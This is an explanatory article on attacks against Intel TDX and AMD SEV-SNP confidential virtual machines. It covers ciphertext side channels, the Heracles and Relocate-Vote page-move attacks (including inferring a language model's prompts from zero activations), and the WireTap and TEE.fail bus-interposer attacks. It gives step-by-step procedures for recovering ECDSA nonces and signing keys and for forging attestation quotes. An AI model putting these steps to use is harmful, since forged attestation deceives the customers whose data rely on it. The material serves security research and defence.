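# Attacks on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP: forged quotes, replayed attestation and defeats of ciphertext hiding

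## How confidential virtual machines work and how attestation vouches for them

Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) are server processor features that let a customer run a virtual machine on somebody else's computer while keeping that computer's owner out of the virtual machine's memory. A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. Many virtual machines, called guests, share one physical server, called the host. A program called the hypervisor divides the host's processor time and memory among them.

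A clinic might send patient records to a rented virtual machine for analysis. Encryption protects the records on the network and on disk, but they are in memory as plain text while the virtual machine processes them. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read and change all of that memory, so the clinic has to trust the cloud company, its staff and every highly privileged program on the host. A bug in the provider's software, a malicious insider or a stray crash dump could expose the records, and *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an introduction to SEV-SNP, warns that such leaks often leave no detectable trace.

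A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's own operating system and owner. Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions), released in 2015, protects a single process, which Intel calls an enclave, and at first developers had to rewrite their programs to use it. TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM, so existing software can run in one with few changes. Wilke's doctoral thesis, *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (2025), attributes the industry's shift towards confidential VMs to this convenience. AMD released SEV-SNP in 2020 as the successor to two weaker versions of SEV. Intel announced TDX in 2021, and processors with it went on general sale in December 2023. Intel calls a confidential VM a trust domain (TD).

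Intel and AMD promise that nothing outside the guest can read its memory and registers, or change them unnoticed. They don't promise that the guest will run, because the host can always withhold the resources it needs, as Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, a review that Google carried out with Intel. The customer must still trust the chip maker and the software inside the guest. Everything else on the host counts as hostile, including the hypervisor, the other guests and the BIOS, which is the firmware that starts the machine.

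### TDX: a signed program between hypervisor and guest

Intel's design adds the TDX module, a program signed by Intel that runs in a special processor mode and in a reserved stretch of memory. The hypervisor still schedules guests and assigns their memory pages, but it has to call the module for every operation that involves a TD.

The module's most important job concerns page tables, which translate the memory addresses a guest uses into locations in physical memory. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor controls a guest's page table and can point a guest address at any physical page without the guest noticing. TDX gives each TD two tables. The hypervisor controls the one for shared memory, which TDX leaves unprotected and the guest uses for network and disk traffic. The module controls the one for private memory, and the processor encrypts that table with the TD's own key. *Intel TDX Demystified*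 (2023) explains that the module also keeps a record of every physical page so that no page can belong to two TDs at once.

The processor generates that key at random when the hypervisor creates the TD. The key stays inside the memory controller, the circuit that moves data between processor and memory, and no software handles it. The upper bits of a physical address select the key, and only the module and the TDs may use the values reserved for private memory.

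Encryption alone would let a hostile hypervisor copy or overwrite the encrypted data. So TDX keeps one ownership bit for every 64 bytes of memory, stored in the spare bits that server memory provides for error correction. If software outside the protected mode reads a TD's private memory, it gets zeros. If it writes there, the ownership bit is cleared, and the module permanently shuts down the TD the next time the TD reads that memory.

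Much of this protection consists of code, which keeps growing. Version 1.5 of the module added 34,862 lines, largely to let a running TD move from one server to another. Swidowski and colleagues found five flaws in that version, which Intel has since fixed. One let a hypervisor take over a TD completely, and the other four leaked the module's own confidential memory.

### SEV-SNP: a second processor and a table of owners

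AMD puts the trusted component on a dedicated secure processor (PSP or ASP), a small ARM core on the same chip as the main cores. It runs its own firmware and starts before the main cores do. It generates one encryption key per guest and loads it directly into the memory controller. The hypervisor can send it commands but cannot inspect its internal state.

The hypervisor still controls the page tables that place a guest's pages in physical memory, but the reverse map table (RMP) restrains it. The RMP holds a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) says each entry records the page's owner, the guest address at which the page must appear, and whether the guest has accepted the page. The hardware lets only a page's owner write to it, and after each address translation it compares the result with the RMP and raises a fault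 if they disagree.

To swap the page behind guest address A for another, a hypervisor must first assign the new page to the guest, with an instruction that always clears the page's acceptance mark. It then redirects the page table. On the guest's next access to A, the hardware finds an unaccepted page and raises an exception. Because the guest has already accepted A, the exception must be the result of tampering, and the guest should stop. If it accepts the page again, the protection fails, so the guarantee depends partly on a well-written guest. In the white paper that introduced the design, AMD (2020) sums up the aim as a rule that a guest reading private memory gets either the value it last wrote there or an exception.

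The RMP does not check the hypervisor's reads, because AMD considered encryption enough to make them harmless. On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can therefore read a guest's encrypted memory any number of times, unless the operator has switched on ciphertext hiding, which AMD introduced with its Zen 5 processors. The RMP and the error-correction bits that carry TDX's ownership marks are both stored in ordinary memory chips outside the processor.

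### What the encryption guarantees

In both designs the memory controller encrypts data as it leaves the processor and decrypts it on the way back, in blocks of 16 bytes. The method is AES, the standard block cipher, in a mode called XTS:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the plaintext block and C is the encrypted block, or ciphertext. E is AES encryption under the guest's key, and ⊕ (exclusive or, "xor") compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. T, the tweak, is a number the processor derives from the block's physical address and a random value fixed at start-up. The oldest SEV-SNP processors, AMD's Milan generation, use a closely related mode called XEX, which has the same formula.

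The tweak depends on the address and does not change over time, so the same data written to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. In a toy version with four-bit blocks, suppose the tweak at some address is 0110 and the guest writes 1010 there. The XOR of the two is 1100. If the cipher turns 1100 into 0001, a second XOR with the tweak gives 0111, which is stored in memory. When the guest later writes 1010 to that address again, memory again holds 0111, even if the block has held other values in between. At another address, with tweak 0011, the same data enters the cipher as 1001, so the cipher's output is different.

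This kind of encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. Anyone who can read the ciphertext can tell when a value repeats, without knowing the key. An attacker who can write to the memory chips can put back an old ciphertext, which will decrypt correctly to the old value.

Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot learn what memory contains. Integrity means that the processor detects when somebody has altered it. Freshness means that a read returns the latest value written. XTS provides only confidentiality, and even then it reveals when a value repeats.

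SEV-SNP relies on access control to protect the integrity and freshness of guest memory against hostile software. The RMP stops the hypervisor from writing to a guest's pages, but no cryptographic check on the data backs this up. TDX relies on its ownership bit in the same way. *Intel TDX Demystified* notes that this basic mode leaves individual 64-byte lines open to rollback by someone with direct access to the memory chips. Operators can switch on a stronger mode, in which the processor detects altered data by storing a 28-bit authentication code, a keyed checksum, next to each line. A guessed code has a one-in-268-million chance of being right, and Wilke adds that a failed check permanently disables the memory location, so an attacker gets few tries. But the processor computes the code from the ciphertext, the tweak, the ownership bit and a secret key, none of which records when the line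 was written, so an old line together with its old code should still pass. Neither design therefore guarantees freshness against someone with direct access to the memory.

The original version of Intel SGX protected memory against replay. It kept a counter for every block and mixed it into the encryption, so that writing the same data twice gave different ciphertexts. It also stored an authentication code for each block and protected the codes and counters with a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of checksums whose top value never leaves the processor. To replay an old block, an attacker would also have had to restore the old top value. Every read or write meant checking or updating a path through the tree, which grew taller as the protected memory grew, and the extra data took up about 25% more memory. Intel capped the protected area at 256 megabytes, shared by all enclaves on the machine. When it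 redesigned SGX for servers in 2021, it dropped the tree, moved to deterministic encryption and raised the limit to 512 gigabytes per processor socket, about two thousand times as much. Confidential VMs need memory on that scale, and TDX and SEV-SNP also use deterministic encryption without a tree. Restoring the older protections would take new encryption hardware inside the processor. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes other ways to defend TEEs against physical attacks, describes waiting for such hardware as unrealistic.

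### Attestation, step by step

None of this protects the clinic if the cloud company leaves the feature off and claims it is on. Attestation lets a customer check remotely what software is running and on what hardware. It produces a signed statement, which Intel calls a quote and AMD calls an attestation report.

Attestation begins when the host loads the guest. The initial software is loaded unencrypted, so it must contain no secrets. As each page is loaded, the TDX module or AMD's secure processor adds it to a running hash, a short fingerprint of everything loaded so far. On AMD, each step hashes the previous result together with the page's contents, address, type and permissions, so changing a single byte or the order of the pages changes the final value, called the launch measurement. Intel's equivalent, MRTD, covers the guest's firmware, and four more registers let the guest record what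 it loads afterwards, such as the operating system kernel. The customer has to know the correct value in advance, which requires a build process that produces byte-for-byte identical software every time.

Next the customer sends a nonce, a random number never used before. The guest creates a new public and private key pair and hashes the nonce and the public key together. It puts the hash in the report-data field, which holds 64 bytes of the guest's choosing and will be covered by the signature. The nonce lets the customer distinguish new evidence from old evidence sent again. The public key ties the evidence to whoever holds the matching private key, which is meant to stop a compromised machine from passing off a sound machine's evidence as its own.

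On AMD, the secure processor signs the attestation report itself with the VCEK, a key that depends on both the individual chip and its firmware version. Cloud companies that don't want to reveal which chip a customer is on can use another key, the VLEK, instead. On Intel, the processor first produces a local report that only the same machine can check. A program called the quoting enclave checks this report and signs it with an attestation key, which turns it into a quote. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide for operators, TDX attestation requires SGX to be switched on because the quoting enclave is an SGX enclave.

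On both Intel and AMD, attestation depends partly on the memory protection it is meant to prove. Intel's quoting enclave keeps its private key in SGX memory, which current servers protect with the deterministic encryption described above, without freshness. AMD's signing key stays in the secure processor, but the guest's measurement sits in a page of ordinary memory that the secure processor encrypts and the RMP locks.

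The customer then follows a chain of certificates from the signature up to a key that the chip maker publishes:

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Signed evidence | Quote | Attestation report |
| Key that signs it | Attestation key, generated by the quoting enclave | VCEK, specific to one chip and firmware version |
| Key that certifies the signing key | PCK, specific to one platform | ASK, AMD's key for a processor family |
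| Next link | An Intel intermediate authority | ARK, AMD's root key |
| Top of the chain | Intel's root authority | ARK, which signs its own certificate |

Intel operates two intermediate certificate authorities, the SGX Platform CA and the SGX Processor CA. The customer should also check whether the chip maker has revoked any key in the certificate chain. Asad and colleagues warn that a verifier should keep its own copy of AMD's root key, because an attacker on the network could replace a key fetched during verification with a false one.

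A valid signature shows that the evidence came from a genuine processor, but that processor may still be running firmware with known vulnerabilities. The quote or report therefore also includes a trusted computing base (TCB) version, which is the security version of the firmware and microcode. Intel tries to raise the required level twice a year, and the reference data customers use to check quotes expires after 30 days. On AMD, customers set their own minimum and should be checking the version tied to the signing key, which can lag for a while after a firmware update. Customers also compare the launch measurement with the expected value, confirm that debugging is off and check the report-data field.

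The clinic releases its secrets only after that. It typically encrypts a disk key with the guest's public key and sends it to the guest, which decrypts the key and unlocks its disk. The clinic then sends the patient records.

Even when every attestation check works as designed and passes, the measurement only identifies the software in the guest at launch. It does not reflect later changes or show that the software is sound, so a guest with a backdoor can still have an accurate measurement.

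### Three levels of attacker

Attacks on these designs require very different levels of access. The least demanding require only control of the hypervisor, which a rogue administrator has, as does an outsider who has broken into the host. An attacker with this control can pause and resume the guest at will, choose which physical pages it gets, inject interrupts, imitate its devices and time its operations. Intel and AMD mainly had this kind of attacker in mind.

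An attacker who can also replace the BIOS can configure the machine before the protections switch on. The BIOS runs before the hypervisor, tells the processor what memory is installed, and on TDX servers reserves memory for the TDX module. Intel and AMD both treat the BIOS as hostile and have the processor verify its work. On Intel processors, MCHECK, a routine delivered with the microcode, does this. Google's reviewers called MCHECK undocumented, closed-source and complex, and could not examine it because they had no access to its source code.

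At the third level, the attacker also has brief physical access, long enough to open the server and either alter a memory module or fit an interposer, a circuit board between the processor and the module. After that, the attacker can work through software again. Memory encryption is supposed to defeat a thief who pulls out the memory modules and reads them elsewhere, but attacks on the memory bus of a running machine were already out of scope in AMD's white paper. In most clouds, the company that operates the hypervisor also owns the building. Asad and colleagues point out that an SEV-SNP customer distrusts that company to run the hypervisor but trusts it to look after the hardware.

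## What repeated ciphertext reveals, and what ciphertext hiding prevents

On an SEV-SNP server without ciphertext hiding, the hypervisor can see whether the contents of a 16-byte block of a guest's encrypted memory have changed or returned to an earlier value. From that it can often work out the data without the key. Researchers call this the ciphertext side channel. A side channel is a leak through a by-product of a computation, such as the time it takes.

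### How one bit shows

In the four-bit example of the previous section, the value 1010 at a certain address always appears in memory as 0111. Suppose that 1001 at the same address appears as 1100, and that a program in the guest processes a secret key one bit at a time. For each bit, it writes 1001 to that address if the bit is 1, and 1010 if it is 0.

| Round | Key bit | Value written | Ciphertext in memory |
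|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1001 | 1100 |
| 2 | 0 | 1010 | 0111 |
| 3 | 1 | 1001 | 1100 |
| 4 | 1 | 1001 | 1100 |
| 5 | 0 | 1010 | 0111 |

The hypervisor can read only the last column. That column doesn't show which ciphertext stands for which bit, but only two keys fit the pattern, 10110 and 01001, and the hypervisor can try both. A 256-bit key would also be narrowed to two candidates, out of 2^256. If the hypervisor has ever observed the program writing a known value to that address, it can build a small dictionary of values and ciphertexts and use it to identify the correct key.

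Nothing changes in memory between rounds 3 and 4, so the hypervisor must also detect that a write took place. It controls the page tables, so it can withdraw write permission from the page. The guest's next write then stops the guest and returns control to the hypervisor, which copies the ciphertext, restores the permission and lets the guest continue. For finer control, the hypervisor can set a timer that interrupts the guest after every instruction.

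Real cryptographic code behaves much like the toy program. AMD (2022), in a guidance paper for software developers, describes a signature routine that swaps two numbers if the current key bit is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0. Careful programmers write both numbers back to memory either way, so the routine runs the same instructions in the same time. The ciphertext still reveals the bit, because both blocks change when the bit is 1 and neither changes when it is 0.

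### CipherLeaks and constant-time code

*CIPHERLEAKS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presented the first attack of this kind, which monitors the page where the processor saves a guest's registers. Registers hold the values the processor is working on, and their contents are saved to this reserved page whenever the guest stops running. The processor encrypts the page, but it always saves each register to the same address. The hypervisor can interrupt the guest at any time, so it can take a snapshot of the encrypted registers at almost any point in a calculation.

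The team used this to steal private keys from OpenSSL, a cryptographic library. According to *What is CIPHERLEAKs?*, the attack's website, a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the numbers 0 to 31 was enough to recover an RSA private key. For ECDSA, another signature method, a dictionary for only 0 and 1 was enough to recover the secret random number used to create a signature, from which the attacker could calculate the private key with simple arithmetic. Both attacks recovered their target with 100% accuracy.

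OpenSSL's developers had written both routines to run in constant time, the standard defence against side channels. In constant-time code, a secret must not affect which instructions run, which memory addresses the program accesses, or the inputs to instructions whose duration depends on them, such as division. These rules hide the secret from an attacker who can measure timing or observe the access pattern. They don't restrict the values that the program computes and stores, which have to depend on the key.

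AMD responded in August 2021 with a feature that scrambles the registers with a new random value every time the processor saves them, so that equal contents no longer give equal ciphertexts. The feature requires SEV-SNP and a third-generation or later EPYC server processor, and it protects only the register page. Li, Wilke and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP* that any page can leak in the same way, including the working memory of ordinary programs and the operating system's records.

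For the rest of memory, AMD left the defence to programmers. In a 2022 paper, it suggested storing a random number or a counter beside each secret so that the block never repeats, or masking the secret with a random value before writing it. In the swap example, the program can write its results to a different address each time. Researchers have since built tools to find the leaks and compilers to close them, including *CipherGuard* (2025). These defences slow programs down, and each program has to be rebuilt to use them.

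### Heracles: testing guesses by moving pages

CipherLeaks and its immediate successors could recover only values that repeated, which excluded a password typed once. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) showed how to read such data too, starting from a memory-management command. Hypervisors move guests' pages around in physical memory, for example to gather scattered free space into larger blocks. On SEV-SNP a hypervisor cannot do this by copying, because the tweak depends on the address and the copied ciphertext would decrypt to nonsense. It has to use a command that makes the secure processor decrypt the page at its old location and encrypt it again, under the same key, for the new one. The guest is not notified.

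With this command, the hypervisor can check a guess about a secret at physical location X:

1. It keeps a copy of the ciphertext at X.
2. It sends the guest ordinary network packets filled with the guess, which the guest's operating system stores in its own protected memory.
3. It has the secure processor move the secret's page elsewhere and move the page with the guess to X.
4. It compares the new ciphertext at X with the copy. If they match, the guess was right. If not, it tries another.

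Cryptographers call this a chosen-plaintext oracle, a way for an attacker to encrypt chosen data under a key they don't have. The oracle works on whole 16-byte blocks, and guessing a random one would take 2^127 tries on average. But if the attacker already knows 15 of the bytes, they can find the last one in at most 256 tries. So the researchers looked for programs that put one unknown byte at a time into a block whose other contents they knew.

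Sudo, the Linux command for running programs with administrator rights, fills a buffer with zeros and then reads the password into it one character at a time. After the first character, the block holds one unknown byte and fifteen zeros. The hypervisor stops the guest there, finds the byte in at most 256 guesses, and lets the guest read the next character, which is again the only unknown. A full block therefore takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. A 16-character password took about 6.5 seconds, and the attack succeeded every time. Everything a user types into Bash, the usual Linux command line, leaks the same way.

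The Linux kernel's routine for copying memory was harder to attack because the processor moves 96 bytes in one uninterruptible step. Schlüter and colleagues made the processor copy single bytes instead by marking the pages as uncacheable, which a hypervisor is allowed to do. They also had to know what the destination held before the copy. For copies of more than eight bytes, it held only zeros in 67 to 87% of cases, depending on the size, including the buffers for disk-encryption keys. Leaking random data took an average of 1.3 seconds per byte.

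To recover a session cookie from Mongoose, a small web server, the attacker makes the victim's browser send requests of varying length. These shift the cookie's position in the server's memory so that one new byte at a time falls into a known block. The attacker needs some control over the victim's browser, for instance through a malicious web page open in another tab.

The fifth target was a secret exponent in mbedTLS, a cryptographic library. The library stores two variables in one block, and together they can take only 24 combinations of values, so the hypervisor could look up each ciphertext in a dictionary. The researchers also describe loops in which a secret bit shares a block with a counter. The ciphertext never repeats, so the older attacks fail, but anyone who can predict the counter has only two values to test. AMD's advice to pad secrets with a counter therefore protects against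 Heracles only if the counter starts from an unpredictable number. AMD did recommend a random start, but its reason was to avoid repeats when a program reuses memory.

Heracles is slower than CipherLeaks. Recovering a random byte takes up to 2.5 seconds, including half a second for page moves that better programming could not eliminate. The guest's program is paused during this time. An attacker can hide the delay by collecting ciphertexts quickly and testing the guesses later, while the user is disconnected. The team ran its attacks on a Zen 3 processor from 2021 and confirmed that the page-move command also worked on two newer models. It did not get instruction-by-instruction interruption working on newer generations. The attacks on memory copying and mbedTLS need that precision, but the attacks on Bash and sudo don't.

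### Relocate-Vote: finding the zeros

In *Relocate-Vote*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) abused the same command without guessing. Most of the team worked at the University of Toronto, with co-authors at Seneca Polytechnic and the University of British Columbia. They reported the attack to AMD in January 2025, the same month as the Zurich group.

The attack relies on memory containing many zeros. The hypervisor moves many guest pages in turn to a single physical page and records the ciphertext in each of its 256 blocks. Each block's tweak stays the same throughout, so the ciphertext that appears most often in a block is almost certainly that of zero. The team learned the ciphertext of zero for all 256 blocks from 4,096 pages in about eight seconds. The hypervisor can then move any guest page to the same physical page and back in two milliseconds to find out which of its blocks are zero.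 The guest doesn't have to write anything during the attack, so data that has been in memory for hours is exposed too.

An attacker can use a map of the zeros in a guest's memory to help locate program libraries and recover data. Operating systems load libraries at random addresses so that an intruder who finds a bug doesn't know which addresses to target. The guest's page tables record those addresses and are mostly empty, so the positions of the few filled entries narrow the addresses down. For five common server programs, Yan and colleagues cut the possible locations of the standard C library from 8,388,608 to between 35 and 104 on average, and the true address was among them in 49 of 50 runs. They also recovered the shape of a patient's head from a public CT scan while a program in the guest was converting it to a 3D model, although they had to fit eight pieces together by hand.

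Their last target was a large language model. Some models use a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zeros, and which numbers become zero depends on the text. The researchers gave a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, modified to use ReLU, 39,585 prompts that each asked for the coordinates of a named place. They recorded only whether all four numbers in each block of four were zero, then trained a linear model to predict the place's latitude and longitude from those records. On prompts not used in training, the linear model explained 80% of the variation in the coordinates. Earlier researchers, who could read the complete internal state of an unmodified model, had reached about 90%.

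This is weaker evidence than the other two cases. The team used recorded activations to simulate what the hypervisor would see, and the attacker knew both the model and the wording of the prompt. Many language models use smoother functions instead of ReLU, and these seldom produce exact zeros. Two earlier attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, had used the older form of the side channel to recover a neural network's weights and its inputs. Yan and colleagues point out that both attacks were incomplete because they assumed the attacker could already separate the victim's writes from all others.

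In May 2025, AMD published a firmware specification that lets operators restrict the page-move command. AMD told the Zurich group that this was a feature update, not a response to their report. The restriction blocks both attacks without directly reducing performance, and operators can install it on existing servers through a firmware update. But it makes memory harder to manage, and it does not stop CipherLeaks-style attacks, which never move a page. Schlüter and colleagues also found a second component on AMD's chips, disabled by default, that can move encrypted pages. They could not tell whether the new restriction covers it.

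### Ciphertext hiding

AMD counters this family of attacks by stopping the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. With ciphertext hiding on, the hardware checks the hypervisor's reads of memory as well as its writes. If the hypervisor reads a guest's private page, it gets 0xff in every byte, so it can no longer see whether a block has changed or check a guess against the ciphertext. Schlüter and colleagues could not test the feature, but they conclude that it fully stops Heracles and software-based ciphertext attacks in general, and they recommend that every cloud company deploy it.

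Ciphertext hiding needs a fifth-generation EPYC processor, the Zen 5 line that AMD calls Turin, so operators cannot add it to older machines with an update. Yan and colleagues add that the server's memory must run in DDR-BF, an optional DDR5 mode.

Ciphertext hiding is off by default in Linux, and the host's administrator has to switch it on. The setting comes from AMD's Kalra, in *[PATCH v9 2/2] KVM*, an August 2025 change to the hypervisor built into Linux. Christopherson (2025), who maintains that part of the code, accepted it on September 18. When the Zurich group tried to enable hiding on a Zen 5 server, SEV-SNP failed to start and gave an error, even though the server advertised support for hiding. The group therefore couldn't measure the slowdown, which AMD's documentation warns may be large.

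A customer can require ciphertext hiding in the guest policy, a set of conditions that the customer fixes at launch and the firmware enforces. Yan and colleagues warn that customers may forget to do this or do it wrongly. The attestation report has a field showing whether hiding is enabled, and a customer who depends on hiding should check it along with the launch measurement.

In mid-2025 none of the three largest clouds offered ciphertext hiding. Yan and colleagues surveyed SEV-SNP instances at Amazon, Microsoft and Google and found third- and fourth-generation processors, which cannot support it. Attestation reports from Microsoft's and Google's machines confirmed that it was off, and none of the three companies let customers request it. The survey predates Linux support for the feature, so the attestation report is a better way to check a newer instance.

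AMD's advice to developers does not fully protect guests on servers without ciphertext hiding. AMD's bulletin *SNPeek* (2026) discusses a research toolkit that measures leaks from SEV-SNP guests. In it, AMD names ciphertext hiding as its remedy for visible ciphertext and places the toolkit's techniques outside its threat model. AMD also tells developers to use constant-time algorithms and avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. But CipherLeaks recovered keys from OpenSSL's constant-time code. Developers whose guests run on older processors still need the padding and masking described in the 2022 paper, which the bulletin does not include.

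On every Intel TDX processor, a hypervisor that tries to read a guest's ciphertext gets zeros, and no setting has to be enabled. Like SEV-SNP, TDX encrypts deterministically, and its module moves pages at the hypervisor's request, so TDX relies on hiding ciphertext to stop Heracles and Relocate-Vote from working through software.

On both platforms, this protection is an access rule that the processor enforces on software. Ciphertext hiding changes what a read instruction returns to the hypervisor but leaves the encryption unchanged, so the same repeating ciphertext still travels over the wires to the memory modules. AMD noted in a 2022 paper that somebody monitoring those wires could use the side channel as well as a hypervisor could, and researchers have since done so with ciphertext hiding switched on. Page moves would help such an attacker. Data that a guest leaves idle does not normally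 cross the wires, but Yan and colleagues argue that moving a page forces the processor to write its data out again in encrypted form, which an interposer can record. Removing the repetition would require the memory controller to use a fresh tweak for every write, which Schlüter and colleagues estimate would at least halve the controller's performance.

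## Reading the memory bus to steal signing keys and forge quotes

The memory bus is the set of wires that connects a processor to its memory modules. An interposer sits between a memory slot and its module, so every signal between the module and the processor passes through it. A passive interposer copies those signals to a recording instrument without changing them. Its operator sees the unencrypted address and the encrypted data of every read and write.

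Ciphertext hiding and its Intel counterpart restrict only what software, including the hypervisor, can read, so an attacker with an interposer on the memory bus can still use the ciphertext side channel.

In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2020) worked out what a program was processing using only the addresses on the bus, which showed the order in which it accessed memory. An earlier estimate put the cost of a bus-tapping setup at about $170,000, and projects that relied on TEEs often argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could attempt such an attack. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) call that figure vastly overestimated in *TEE.fail*, a summary of an attack they had published in October 2025. Their own setup cost less than $1,000.

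Members of the same group at Georgia Tech and Purdue University had already published WireTap on September 30, 2025. WireTap attacked SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with older DDR4 memory. It also cost under $1,000, and according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, it recovered a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. The researchers used that key to forge a quote and join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data encrypted. They then received the secret seed that the network's machines share.

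TDX servers use DDR5 memory, so WireTap could not reach them. TEE.fail, published four weeks later, could.

### Putting the right data on the right wires

TEE.fail requires the attacker to open the server to fit the interposer, and to control the host's operating system or hypervisor while the attack runs. Anyone who owns a server can do both. In a large cloud, an outsider who has broken into the hypervisor lacks physical access, and a technician in the server hall may lack control of the host software.

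Chuang and colleagues tested one server with fifth-generation Intel Xeon Scalable processors and another with AMD's Zen 5. They recorded the signals with a logic analyzer, which samples the voltage on many wires at once. They bought outdated models second-hand that were never intended for DDR5. Each DDR5 module has two separate channels where a DDR4 module has one, which CyberInsider says made the probe simpler to design.

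Old analyzers are cheap because they are slow. Server DDR5 normally makes more than four billion transfers a second on each data wire, and an analyzer that misses some of them produces a useless recording. But whoever controls the machine can run its memory below its rated speed. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the memory speed in the WireTap attack as 1,333 million transfers a second. Max He's *From WireTap to TEE.fail*, an account of the two attacks for the security company Safeheron, describes slowing down the DDR5 memory too. This makes the server sluggish, but a remote customer gets no warning because a quote has no field for memory speed. The WireTap team suggested enforcing higher bus speeds as one defence, which would force attackers to buy faster analyzers but would not change the encryption.

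The interposer can also monitor only one memory channel. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to run TDX or SGX, which means sixteen channels on DDR5. The processor spreads data across all of them, so most of a program's reads and writes never cross the tapped wires.

Chuang and colleagues worked out which physical addresses the processor sends to which channel. They then modified the host's operating system to place the target pages at addresses on the tapped channel. TDX and SGX both permit this because the host still decides where in physical memory a protected page goes.

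Even then, data often stays off the bus because the processor keeps recently used values in caches on the chip. Software on the host can push the victim's data out of the cache, so the processor has to fetch it from memory the next time the program uses it. The attacker also has to know which step of the calculation each recorded ciphertext belongs to. For that, the team paused the protected program with the page-table trick from the previous section, and started and stopped recording in time with the pauses.

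### Looking up the nonce

On Intel, the target was the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), a small SGX program signed by Intel. It holds the PCK and uses it to certify the quoting enclave's attestation key. An attacker who extracts the PCK can certify attestation keys themselves.

Watching the PCK itself cross the bus would be of little use because it is a random 256-bit number. Each of its 16-byte blocks could hold any of 2^128 values, too many to tabulate their ciphertexts. The researchers needed a value that depended on the key but had few possibilities, and they found one in the enclave's signing procedure.

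The PCE signs with ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature method that CipherLeaks also attacked. Each signature uses a new random number k, also called a nonce, which must stay secret, unlike the attestation nonce that a customer sends openly. The signing routine multiplies k by G, a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. Points on the curve can be added, so multiplying G by 3 means G + G + G. Computing kG from k is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover k from kG when k is large.

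Adding G to itself k times would take too long with a 256-bit k, so the routine breaks k into digits. In Intel's code, each digit lies between −16 and 16, and each place is worth 32 times the one to its right. For instance, 1,000 is 1 × 32² − 1 × 32 + 8, so its digits are 1, −1 and 8. The routine works from the leftmost digit to the right. In each round, it multiplies its running total by 32 and adds the current digit times G, which it first stores in a temporary variable.

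That variable can hold only 33 values, one for each possible digit, so it has only 33 possible ciphertexts at a fixed address under a fixed key.

Max He describes how to build the dictionary, using WireTap's target, the quoting enclave, as the example:

1. The attacker writes an enclave of their own. It stores each of the 33 points in turn at one physical address on the tapped channel, and the analyzer records the ciphertext for each.
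2. The host's operating system gives the same physical page to Intel's enclave, arranged so that the temporary variable lands at exactly the same address.
3. The attacker asks Intel's enclave for a signature and pauses it after every round, with the variable flushed from the cache.
4. The analyzer records the ciphertext when the enclave next reads the variable, and the attacker looks it up in the dictionary.

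Suppose the dictionary lists the ciphertext 1A for the digit 1, C7 for −1 and 93 for 8 (real entries are far longer). If the bus shows 1A, C7 and 93 in successive rounds, the nonce k is 1,000. A real nonce has about 52 digits, so recovering it takes about 52 lookups. Chuang and colleagues outline the same lookup for TEE.fail, and they recovered the whole nonce from one signing operation.

The dictionary built with the attacker's enclave also works on Intel's because all SGX enclaves on a machine share one memory encryption key. Trust domains (TDs) don't share keys, so an attacker could not fill a dictionary for one TD by running another. But TDX attestation depends on SGX enclaves, so an attacker who wants to forge TDX evidence can attack those enclaves instead of the TDs.

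Intel's signing routine runs in constant time, but like the OpenSSL routines in the previous section, it still has to store a value that depends on the secret.

### Solving for the private key

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The first comes from the horizontal coordinate of the point kG. The signer computes the second as

s = (h + r d) / k mod n

Here h is the hash of the message, d is the private key, and n is a fixed public number. "Mod n" means taking the remainder after division by n. Dividing a value by k here means finding a number that, when multiplied by k, leaves the same remainder as that value.

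Anyone who receives the signature and the message knows r, s, h and n. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d, which is why publishing signatures is normally safe. If k leaks, only d is unknown. Multiplying both sides by k gives s k = h + r d, and so

d = (s k − h) / r mod n

In a toy case, n = 23, the private key is d = 7, the message hash is h = 4, the nonce is k = 5 and r = 9. The signer computes h + r d = 4 + 63 = 67, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 23. The signer then divides 21 by 5 modulo 23, which means finding a number whose product with 5 leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 23. That number is 18, because 5 × 18 = 90 = 3 × 23 + 21. The signature is r = 9, s = 18.

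The attacker has read k = 5 from the bus. They compute s k − h = 90 − 4 = 86, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. The private key multiplied by 9 must leave the same remainder, so the key is 7, because 9 × 7 = 63 = 2 × 23 + 17.

With real keys, n is close to 2^256, and an ordinary computer still does this calculation in well under a second. Besides k, the attacker needs r and s, which are readable in the quote because the attestation scheme for servers does not encrypt it. WireTap proposes encrypting the signature inside the quote, which would hide r and s from the attacker.

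The attacker needs only one leaked nonce, because the private key stays the same across signatures. They can then remove the interposer, restore the memory to full speed and return the server to service.

### From one key to any quote

WireTap stole an attestation key, which signs quotes. TEE.fail went one link higher in Intel's certificate chain and stole the PCK.

With the PCK, the attacker can generate a new attestation key on any computer and sign a false statement that the new key belongs to Intel's quoting enclave. The chain verifies because Intel's certificate for the PCK is genuine and every signature below it is valid. The new key can sign both SGX and TDX quotes, since both depend on the PCE, and no TEE has to be running. According to Chuang and colleagues, nobody had previously extracted an attestation key from a fully patched TDX system.

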